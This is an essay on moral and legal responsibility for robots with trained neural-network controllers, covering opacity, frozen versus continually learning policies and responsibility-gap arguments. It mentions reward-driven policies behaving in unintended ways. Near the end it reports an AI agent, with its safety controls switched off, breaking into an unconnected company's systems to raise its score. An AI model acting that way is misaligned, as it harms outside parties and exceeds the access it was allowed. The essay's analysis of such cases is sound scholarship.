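# Robots that learn: opacity, unpredictability and responsibility for trained controllers

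## Programmed and trained robot controllers, and the conditions for responsibility

A robot is a machine with sensors, which detect some of its surroundings, and actuators, such as wheels and grippers, which act on those surroundings. Its controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers have long written controllers as rules, and many robots still work that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical industrial robot follows a completely defined script in a tightly controlled environment and learns nothing. A growning number of robots instead have a trained controller. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which engineers tune to match examples or improve a score. No one wrote the rules such a robot acts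 on, and no one can predict exactly what it will do on every occasion.

Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about who is responsible when a trained robot hurts someone, what it means for people to control it, and whether learning makes a machine autonomous in a sense that matters morally. They also use some of the same words for different things.

### One robot, built twice

Suppose a delivery robot must drive along a hospital corridor without running into people. One team of engineers gives it a written rule to stop if anything is within one metre. Anyone who can read the program can read the rule. An engineer who thinks one metre is too close can change the number to 1.5 and know what she has changed, and she can work out many of the consequences on paper before the robot moves.

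*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) shows how much can be worked out on paper. It applied stop rules, with thresholds from 0.3 to 1 metre, to the recorded positions of pedestrians in three scenes. A rule that uses the true distance across the ground makes no errors on such data, by construction. A cruder rule that uses only sideways distance missed none of 73,026 dangerous moments, as a proof had guaranteed, but most of its stops were needless. With the threshold at half a metre, 7.5% of its stops were warranted in one scene, 20.0% in another and 18.8% in the third. A simple model that spreads people evenly over the ground had predicted 7.5%, 21.4% and 20.9%. An engineer could therefore have predicted roughly how many stops would be needless without running a single trial. These figures take the pedestrians' positions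 as given, but a robot has to find the people first, and the software that picks them out of a camera image is often a trained network itself.

A second team trains the corridor robot and ends up with a policy, the function from observations to actions that a controller computes. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) compares several navigation methods for driving among people. All of them take in raw scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and return continuous motion commands. A policy that goes straight from scan to command has no line of code that reads "stop". If the robot halts for a nurse, it does so because the policy computed a speed close to zero from that scan. An engineer who opens the file finds a long list of parameters, no single one of which sets the one-metre stopping distance.

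She can still read things like the score that training raised and the list of situations the robot practised in, and she can run tests. The navigation researchers tested their policies in six situations from training and three new ones, including a door crossing, and counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. Such tests support statistical prediction, which is knowing how often a kind of outcome will occur over many occasions. This differs from single-action prediction, which is knowing in advance what the robot will do on a particular occasion. The first team can make many single-action predictions from its written rule.

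Changing the trained robot is harder too. It has no threshold to raise, so the team alters the score or the practice situations, trains again and repeats the tests, since a change meant for doorways may also have altered what happens in open halls. Alternatively, the team can leave the policy alone and put written code around it. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot with a filter between the navigation software and the motors. Like the first team's rule, the filter is written code. It lowers the forward speed as an obstacle comes nearer and sets it to zero at a critical distance. The designers added it because they worried that the learned policy might steer the robot close to obstacles to leave more room for the person it guides.

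Both versions of the corridor robot operate in a closed loop, where each action changes the world and therefore the next observation. If the robot edges left, its next scan shows a different stretch of wall, and a visitor who was about to pass on that side steps the other way. The one-metre rule gives the same command at ninety centimetres however the robot got there. The route matters more with a trained policy, because a small early difference can lead the robot into situations that its training never covered.

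### Training by reward and training by example

In reinforcement learning, a robot, usually a simulated one at first, improves by trial and error as the training program adjusts its controller's parameters to increase a numerical reward. The engineers decide what earns or loses points, but not how the robot gets them, so it may behave in ways they did not intend. *TASC* (2026) describes a policy for a service robot among simulated pedestrians. The robot seldom ran out of time, but with ten pedestrians around it had a collision rate of 17.4%. According to the paper, the same incentives most plausibly explain both results. It proposes an explicit constraint on collisions instead of a heavier penalty in the reward, together with simulated pedestrians that give way as real ones do. It adds that a stop rule alone would not be enough.

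In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot themselves, and the training program fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrated actions, without using a score. This is the usual way to make a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes how developers start from a model that has already learned from internet-scale collections of images and text, then train it further on large sets of robot demonstrations. At each step, the finished model takes the instruction, recent images and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts a short sequence of future actions. Developers can also combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *Foundation Models in Robotics*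 (2026), a review, lists both among the methods for fine-tuning a model after its first training.

An engineer can read even less from these models than from the corridor robot. Chandra, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *ActionGround*, point out that nothing in such a policy explicitly represents the phases of a task or the physics that the arm must obey, so an engineer has no variable to look up to see whether the arm has finished reaching and begun to grasp. Test scores help, but they can be coarse. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, examined how the robot moved in successful runs only. In one, with the camera angle shifted, a simulated arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. They also found models with comparable success rates under the same disturbance whose motions differed substantially,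 which matters to a person standing next to the arm.

### Frozen policies and learning in operation

A frozen policy is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change once the robot is in use. With learning in operation, they keep changing. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for learning in operation, defines the difference exactly. A policy maps the robot's current internal state to a probability for each action, while a learning rule maps everything that has happened so far to a probability for each policy. In a robot with a frozen policy, the learning rule has settled permanently on one policy. The paper's smallest example is a network with 64 parameters. Training changes the parameters in steps, and if the step size eventually goes to zero, they stay fixed from then on.

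Several arguments about responsibility hold for only one of the two arrangements. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home whose lifting robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower runs outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. If the robot's policy was frozen and included no deliberate randomness, an identical copy on the manufacturer's bench would have done the same thing with the same inputs, and a lucky or thorough enough tester could have found the fault. If the robot had been changing its parameters in Tom's room for months, the policy that hurt him may never have existed anywhere else. The complaint that no one can read the network applies to both robots, but the complaint that the machine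 is no longer the one its makers tested applies only to the second.

Trained policies in robots sold or deployed in 2025 and 2026 are usually frozen. Behdin and colleagues describe the norm as training offline and then freezing the policy on deployment. They oppose the practice and so may overstate how common it is, but *Dejavu* (2025) also calls deployed vision-language-action models "typically frozen", because the computers on board real robots cannot support frequent large-scale retraining. Neither paper counts products. However, the two commercial systems that Behdin and colleagues cite as successes of continual learning are a code-completion tool and Lyft's program for matching drivers to passengers, which suggests that continual learning is still uncommon in commercial robots. Their robotics case concerns the trouble that policies have when they move from simulation to physical machines.

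Retraining in versions falls between the two arrangements. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), the system collects demonstrations from its own runs, retrains the policy on them, and adopts the new version only if it improves the skills the retraining targeted. Over ten simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 64.8% with a frozen policy to 73.8%. Retraining on a fixed schedule without the check reached only 65.8%. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of real robots whose pooled experience is used to improve a shared policy. Arrangements like these leave a point between versions when somebody could test the new policy and refuse it, but the company decides whether a person does so.

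Freezing a network's parameters does not stop a robot from changing. *Dejavu* attaches a store of past experience to a frozen network, so the robot's behaviour can still change. The best argument for freezing is that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that the catalogue goes out of date, because an industrial arm that repeats one task for years wears at the joints and loses alignment. They are right, but this is a reason to test again and does not show that a robot that rewrites its own policy between tests would be safer. On that point they mostly refer to research on safe reinforcement learning that is still in progress.

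### Opacity and unpredictability

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's article on computer simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to trust its result. The one-metre rule is therefore opaque to a visitor the robot has just stopped for but transparent to the engineer who wrote it, and the visitor can learn the rule by asking. Humphreys also defined a stronger form, essential opacity, which asking cannot remove. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) recounts how Humphreys later extended his account to neural networks.

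It is easy to slide from "no one can read it" to "no one can predict it". Neither implies the other.

Consider first a program that anyone can read. Take a number between 0 and 1, call it x, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. A schoolchild can check every step with a pencil. But if two runs start from numbers that differ by one part in a million, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, on average, and after about twenty steps the two runs have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a robot used this formula to choose between left and right turns, starting from a sensor reading that is good to six decimal places. It would have the most readable controller in the building, and no one could say which way it would turn at the thirtieth step. (The more familiar example of chaos, a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, is less clean. Its equations yield only to long numerical computation,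 which Humphreys himself counts as opaque.)

*TASC* reports the reverse case. Its researchers trained eight policies, using two variants of the design with four random starting points each. Under six of the policies, the robot stood still whenever no pedestrian was present, though under all eight it drove normally when at least one was. This behaviour was unintended, and the paper calls it a defect. Still, someone who has watched one of the six freeze in an empty hall can predict fairly confidently what it will do in the next empty hall, without understanding its parameters. She could not have predicted this from the training procedure, because in each variant three policies had the defect and one did not, although only the random starting point differed. An engineer therefore has to test the specific policy she means to release, since policies trained in the same way can each behave consistently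 and still differ from one another.

### What responsibility requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually set for a person to be responsible for something. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over it, and the epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger, but if he took the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame unless the mistake was his own fault, for example because he had walked past a sign saying what the button did. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

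Philosophers usually hold that a person meets the epistemic condition if she could reasonably have foreseen the consequence, even if she did not. They disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some require that John could have expected a broken arm, while others require only that he could have expected somebody to get hurt. An engineer who releases the trained corridor robot cannot foresee that it will clip a particular visitor at a particular door, but if about one in six of her own tests ended in a collision, she can foresee that it will hit people. Whether she meets the epistemic condition for the visitor's injury therefore depends on how specific the foresight has to be, and very little on how neural networks work.

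The control condition raises a different difficulty, because the engineer is not there when the collision happens. She controlled the release, weeks earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a principle of Carolina Sartorio's that covers such cases: a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she meets the epistemic condition for the result. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that responsibility cannot be traced back in this way when the machine learns. This would leave a responsibility gap, where someone seems owed an answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

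A person can owe an explanation for what a robot did without deserving blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated several meanings of "responsible". In the weakest sense, being responsible for a collision means only being one of its causes. Porter and colleagues hold that a robot can be responsible in this sense but not morally or legally, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. For people, they distinguish two degrees of moral responsibility. If the engineer released the robot voluntarily and could have foreseen the consequences, the release is attributable to her and it is fair to ask for her reasons. Many philosophers call this duty to answer "answerability", though they do not all use the term in quite the same way. She deserves blame,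 with the resentment and demands for apology that go with it, only if she also failed in a moral duty or in the care she owed to others. She may be able to explain that the tests were thorough, the remaining risk was small, and the robot freed nurses for more important work. In that case, she has given the visitor the explanation she owed and is not to blame.

Legal liability has its own conditions. In common-law countries, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Strict liability, which in many places applies to makers of defective products, requires compensation for harm without proof of fault. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay an injured visitor even if no one wronged them. Conversely, an engineer who releases a robot she knows to be dangerous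 deserves blame even if by luck it injures nobody, but then there is no injured person to sue her for negligence. Proving that nobody is to blame for an accident would not settle who has to explain it or who has to pay for it.

"Autonomy" is ambiguous in the same way. Engineers mean operational autonomy, which is acting for a time without human input. Porter divides this into independence from direct intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. Philosophers more often mean personal autonomy, which is governing oneself by goals or reasons that are one's own, and they disagree about what makes a goal one's own.

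## The argument that learning leaves no one responsible

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the control condition. The notion of control that he takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza is a demanding one, since it also includes the epistemic condition and a free choice among real alternatives. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
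2. She has enough control only if she can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control over it.
5. So it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

The last step assumes that only the maker or the operator could be responsible. Matthias attributes the behaviour to the machine but does not propose blaming it. He thinks society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap, and he considers the first option unrealistic because simple, verifiable programs cannot handle tasks like planetary exploration or traffic control. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as the same, though strict liability makes the argument weaker for compensation than for blame.

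### Control and the operating manual

Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which Matthias supports with an account of how makers and users of ordinary machines divide responsibility. An operating manual lists what a device will do in normal use, so the operator can use it predictably and as she decides. By switching it on, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the device does something the manual doesn't list, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

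Some accidents have no responsible person even under this scheme. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible, and that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries about a growing class of machines for which having nobody responsible would be the usual result.

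The maker of a learning machine cannot list all its reactions in a manual, because some of them do not exist yet. One example is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an important executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can answer that the system has changed its own parameters since installation, so no one at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. The company might even have a proof that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but that would not rule out a long wait on a particular morning.

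In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. This is still a large concession, because the manufacturer did control the decision to sell.

In his other main example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony sold from 1999. The robot keeps adjusting its walking style, learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child by galloping into them. No engineer programmed the robot to gallop, and the parents who switched it on had no reason to expect that it would. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

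### What the designer loses

Matthias supports the third premise with a short history of programming. The author of a conventional program writes every statement, so she can inspect the program, find an error and fix it. Matthias argues that each newer technique takes away some of this control.

With a rule-based expert system, the programmer no longer decides the order in which steps are carried out, because the software searches for its own chain of deductions. She loses little control, since she can still read and correct the stored facts and rules. With a neural network, she can only test it and cannot look up what it has learned or, which Matthias thinks matters even more, what it has failed to learn.

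According to Matthias, reinforcement learning also undermines testing, because the machine keeps learning while it is in use and its parameters change after the test. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, discards the poor ones and recombines the good ones. Because one program writes another, Matthias argues, the designer loses even the control she has over a neural network, where she chooses the layout and what the inputs and outputs mean.

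Mobile agents, such as robot pets and space vehicles, also operate at a physical distance from their designer, who may learn of a fault too late to step in. As the designer's influence shrinks, the surroundings shape the machine more, and they may include a great many people whose effect on it no one can foresee.

The losses that Matthias presents as a steady progression are of different kinds. A carmaker also cannot observe its cars after it sells them, and no one thinks that this alone excuses it. Being unable to read a controller is more serious, and being unable to rely on last month's tests is more serious still.

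Matthias also argues that a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things, some of which will turn out badly. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, for example, the lifts should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should learn to stop. While they are learning, they will sometimes wait on the wrong floor and keep people waiting elsewhere. Matthias therefore considers error a feature of such systems, because they could not adapt without it. The designer has to permit it and cannot remove it as she would a bug.

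One might reply that the company can still know how often its lifts go wrong. Matthias answers in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, this is no guarantee against errors, and so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He gives no further argument. The footnote shows that by prediction he means predicting single actions. If statistical prediction gave a person enough control, the lift company might well have enough.

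### What survives when the policy is frozen

Of the first three premises, only the third is about learning. Most of the support for it comes from robots that keep learning during operation, but trained robots now in use usually have frozen policies.

A company that sells a robot with a frozen policy cannot say that the parameters have changed since the sale. The argument that a learning robot must make errors mostly fails too, because the trial and error ends before the robot goes to work and often takes place in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt. The finished robot will still make mistakes, but it learns nothing from them, so its designer has no need to allow them for the sake of learning. The network is still just as opaque, and no one can read the parameters and write a complete list of the robot's reactions for the manual.

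*Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* describes how Hornby, Takamura and colleagues used an evolutionary program to find gaits for the real AIBO, after Sony's engineers had failed to produce good dynamic gaits by hand. One of the evolved gaits passed Sony's quality assurance tests and went into a model that sold more than 10,000 units. No one had written that gait either, but Sony could test it before the sale, whereas the galloping dog in the thought experiment acquires its gait afterwards, in the family's apartment.

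The maker of a frozen controller can do as Sony did and test the exact policy it sells, then state how often the robot fails under given conditions. That would be a kind of manual, but a statistical one, which Matthias rejects in the footnote about the lifts. His argument depends heavily on that footnote for frozen policies. He has a second argument for machines that keep learning, which is that their failure rates go out of date.

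He still holds this view two decades on. In an interview with The Irish Times, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he says that the gap still has no accepted solution and is widening into an "abyss". He also says that AI is not the main problem, and that societies had already stopped holding large companies and the rich to account.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) reaches a similar conclusion by considering each candidate for responsibility in turn. In its example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

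The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left their care.

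The commanding officer is a harder case. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that the comparison with artillery may be close enough for a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that no one can always predict it. But he thinks real autonomy involves more than unpredictability. A weapon that chose its own targets would be acting on ends of its own, and the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. At some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" disobey its orders remains somewhat mysterious.

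The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be blamed.

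Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that in a just war someone must be responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He accepts that accidents happen, but argues that it would be wrong to use a weapon if typically no one is responsible for the deaths it causes. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push armies to drop that requirement.

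Very little of this applies to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. The robot is hard to predict, but it has no ends of its own in Sparrow's sense, so it is like the artillery, and the hospital that deploys it is responsible for it as the officer is for the artillery. Sparrow disagrees with Matthias here, since he does not think that unpredictability alone excuses the person who gives the order. His premise about war also has no obvious counterpart in a hospital, since peacetime societies accept some accidents for which no one is to blame, as Matthias says of the vehicle on Mars.

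### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow have described only one gap, the one concerning blame, and that there are at least three others. The gaps have different sources, and opacity and unpredictability contribute more to some than to others.

| Gap | What is missing | Role of unpredictability | Role of opacity | Other sources |
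|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong | Gives people a legitimate excuse | Makes the harm harder still to foresee | Many people who each contribute a little |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Minor | Central, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis made with a trained network | Long chains of decisions, trade secrets |
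| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | Minor | One source among several | Outsourcing, and the shift of discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | None directly | None directly | Poor training, professional culture, pressure from superiors |

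The culpability gap is older than learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms for which every individual has an excuse. In their newer example, a partly automated car crashes. The driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data went into the system, a standards agency and a licensing agency may all have contributed to the crash, which was avoidable, though none of them could reasonably have foreseen it.

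Moral accountability is close to answerability. Freezing a robot's policy removes one source of unpredictability and so may narrow the culpability gap, but the network stays just as opaque and its makers can explain what it did no better than before. A perfectly readable controller would not help with active responsibility either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that limiting the harm her products do is not her job, and she could believe this even about a robot with a one-line program. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the whole concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

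### An impossibility theorem and its fit to robots

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and they divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- An agent gets a share only if its action made a difference to the probability of the outcome.
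- An agent's share cannot be larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given what it did and what it knew.
- At least one agent's share reaches some minimum size.
- The shares add up to one.

The difficulty arises when a feedback loop contains at least one person and at least one AI agent. Each AI agent has one score for how much of its behaviour comes from its own policy instead of a human-aligned one, and another for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let *a* be the smallest product of these two scores for any AI agent in the loop. According to the paper's central lemma, there are some outcomes that no member of the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no member's share of responsibility can exceed that figure. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than one when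 *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

In one worked example, a trading firm's smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is two thirds. With *a* at 0.621, the shares can still add up to 1. With *a* at 0.7, each share is at most 0.3 and the total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits cannot fix this, and that more transparency helps only if it lowers *a*. The theorem does not apply if people review the AI agents' output and nothing feeds back to the agents.

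The theorem seems to suit robots in one respect, since the corridor robot and a visitor react to each other and so form a loop of two, with a threshold of one half. Its assumptions about the machine suit robots less well. The model treats each AI agent's policy as a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that this is less natural for networks trained end to end, which many robot controllers are, and they offer a substitute measure that one could estimate from logs. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, though they expect the result to extend to continuous ones such as motor commands. Finally, the theorem requires the feedback to settle into a single stable pattern, so it does not cover a robot and a visitor who keep stepping to the same side to let each other pass.

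The second axiom is a much bigger problem, even without robots. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger, and the victim dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so his share is at most one sixth. No one else did anything, yet the shares must add up to one. The axioms therefore contradict each other in a case with one person, no machine and no loop. The same problem arises with any rare accident, including one with a robot that runs on written rules. The paper does argue that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but its argument assumes that the foreseen probabilities add up to at least one, which excludes such cases.

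Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by citing work on tort law that would scale a defendant's liability to the probability that his action caused the harm. But this probability is judged after the harm has happened. Once the victim is dead, the probability that the man with the revolver caused the death is close to one, whatever the odds were when he pulled the trigger.

The lemma handles common outcomes poorly. If the corridor robot bumps into people on nine trips out of ten, anyone who has seen the record can foresee a bump with a probability of about 0.9, however independent the robot's workings are. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the overall probability of the outcome, but the lemma omits that term, and the proof does not explain why. The lemma therefore leaves out statistical prediction, much as Matthias does in his footnote, although he gives a reason.

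The computer experiments do not settle any of this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 artificial groups at random and found the predicted threshold in all of them, but they say this checks the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems.

Even if the mathematics were sound, the theorem would not apply to the people Matthias had in mind. It allows AI agents a share of the responsibility, so a division could satisfy all four axioms and still assign much of it to the robot. The theorem also covers only outcomes that no one outside the loop affected. The engineer who trained the corridor robot is not in the corridor, but she determined how it reacts to a visitor. If she had trained it differently or kept it in the laboratory, the collision might not have happened.

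## The argument that people remain responsible for what they cannot predict

Few of Matthias's critics dispute his premise that no one can predict every action of a trained robot. Some instead deny that responsibility always requires control, or that control requires predicting individual actions. Others look for an earlier decision that someone controlled. The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that there may be a responsibility gap but doubts that it would matter much.

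### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, reject the premise that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. They accept that philosophers usually apply this rule to moral responsibility, but they think Matthias is wrong to extend it to every kind of responsibility. Courts have long made people pay for harms they did not control. Parents pay for damage done by their children, pet owners for damage done by their pets, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers of goods pay even though their causal connection to the damage is looser still, under the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, roughly that whoever takes the profits should bear the losses. Marino and Tamburrini argue that the important decisions in such cases are which kinds of damage a society can tolerate and who should compensate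 the victims, and that courts need not start by looking for a person who knew what would happen and could have stopped it. They treat learning robots as another such case and conclude that there is no responsibility gap.

They describe parents as liable for failing to provide adequate education, care or supervision. Such parents had some control over the child and used it badly, so the example doesn't show that people can be responsible without having control. Producers are a better example, because a manufacturer may owe compensation even if it did everything right, on the grounds that it expected to profit from the product. On this principle, the maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog would owe the injured child's medical costs whether or not anyone could have predicted the gallop. Otherwise the family would pay for the failings of a product that earned the company money.

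This answers Matthias's claim that the maker of a learning machine cannot be liable, but not his claim that the maker cannot be morally responsible. Marino and Tamburrini come close to agreeing with him on the second claim. They write that the alleged gap "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only", and they bridge it by moving to a different concept of responsibility. Porter objects to this kind of move, arguing that strict liability holds someone responsible without asking whether that person is responsible. She adds that H. L. A. Hart denied that people have a moral duty to make good a harm for which they are not to blame. If Hart was right, strict liability may be a useful legal arrangement, but it is not based on moral responsibility.

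How much this matters depends on what the injured person wants. Money can cover surgery and lost wages, but the child's parents may also want to know whether somebody at the company had watched the dog gallop in the laboratory and done nothing. Matthias never doubted that somebody could pay, since taxes and insurance cover the loss in his example of the vehicle on Mars.

Marino and Tamburrini also give engineers the task of assessing the risks of learning robots and helping to write the rules on liability. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini later outlined a research programme on anticipating such robots' harmful errors in *Learning robots interacting with humans* (2008). An engineer who neglected this work would be open to moral criticism, but only for harms that the work would have helped her foresee.

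### Two hundred foreseeable injuries

Suppose a company puts 10,000 copies of the corridor robot into hospitals. Each robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, and the company expects one injury per 100,000 hours. The fleet runs for 20 million hours a year, so the expected number of injuries is

10,000 × 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200 a year.

If the rate is right and the injuries happen independently, there is a 95% chance that the actual number will fall between about 172 and 228. The chance of a year with no injuries is less than one in 10⁸⁶, so the company can be almost certain that its robots will injure people next year. Yet about 98% of the robots will hurt no one during the year, and no one at the company can predict who will be injured, where or when.

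Matthias dismissed figures of this kind because they cannot rule out errors. That is true, but he was asking who controlled a particular event. The company also had complete control over its decision to release 10,000 robots with this injury rate. It could have released half as many, lowered their top speed or kept them off the children's wards, and it could have estimated how many injuries each choice would prevent. A person who can do this has control over the risk, even if she cannot control a particular collision.

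On this argument, the company is responsible for what happened to each injured visitor, and not only for a statistic. Suppose that each of the 200 victims complains, and the company truthfully tells each of them that it could not have foreseen her injury. If that excuses the company for one injury, it excuses the company for all of them, even though it foresaw about 200. Nobody would accept this excuse from a man who throws bricks off a roof into a crowd and cannot say whom they will hit. Porter likewise argues that if a system has a known rate of false alarms and misses, its users foresee the harms that fall within that rate, even though they do not want them.

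The company is answerable for the 200 injuries because it foresaw them, but it may or may not be to blame. It can defend the release well if people pushing carts along the same corridors would have injured 500 visitors in the same number of hours, but not if a cheap sensor would have prevented 150 of the injuries. Even if the defence is good, 200 people have been injured and no one is to blame.

The calculation also covers only those kinds of accident that went into the rate. Porter sorts harms by whether people foresaw what the system would do and whether they foresaw the harm:

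| What the system does | The harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Foreseen | Errors within a known and accepted rate |
| Foreseen | Unforeseen | A study assistant gives a seventeen-year-old detailed accounts of Nazi medical experiments on children, and the student has flashbacks for weeks |
| Unforeseen | Foreseen | Harmful cases are hard to imagine; a harmless counterpart is the Go program AlphaGo, which won with moves that no human player had seen |
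| Unforeseen | Unforeseen | The lifting robot wrenches Tom's shoulders |

The 200 injuries belong in the top row and Tom's belongs in the bottom one. If no test combined an unusual request with a lawnmower, no estimate included his kind of accident. Porter describes this as the difference between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot even list them all. She notes that decision-makers usually treat uncertainty as risk because they need a threshold to act on.

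An unlisted failure is worse in a fleet with identical frozen policies, because every robot shares it. If a new kind of shiny floor makes one robot misjudge distances, it may do the same to all 10,000. The injuries would then no longer be independent, and their number that year could be far from 200.

### Intentions built into training

According to Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the unpredictability of a trained system does not break its connection to people, because their intentions shape it from start to finish. He writes mostly about chatbots, recommendation systems and American courts, but he makes the claim for all machine learning. Training cannot begin until a person has chosen an objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. He describes five layers of intention, which for the corridor robot might look like this:

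- An engineer decides that the robot should score points for reaching its goal and lose them for collisions.
- The developer chooses the training method and the situations in which the robot practises.
- The hospital chooses the wards and the safeguards.
- A nurse sends the robot on a particular errand.
- Whoever operates the robot afterwards watches for signs of harm and corrects them.

Hilbert holds that each person's responsibility depends on how specific her intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a trained system to a die. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends that result, while someone who makes a fair die intends only the spread of results. She still chose that spread and is responsible for it.

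Behaviour that no one intended is the hard case for this view. Hilbert argues that when a system earns a high score in an unwelcome way, the person who set its objective bears more responsibility, because the system was still acting under that objective. One of his examples is an AI agent whose operators had switched off its safety controls for a security test. Over four and a half days, it broke into the systems of an unconnected company in an attempt to raise its score. Although no one intended the break-in, Hilbert holds that liability requires only that people's intentional decisions made this kind of outcome a foreseeable risk.

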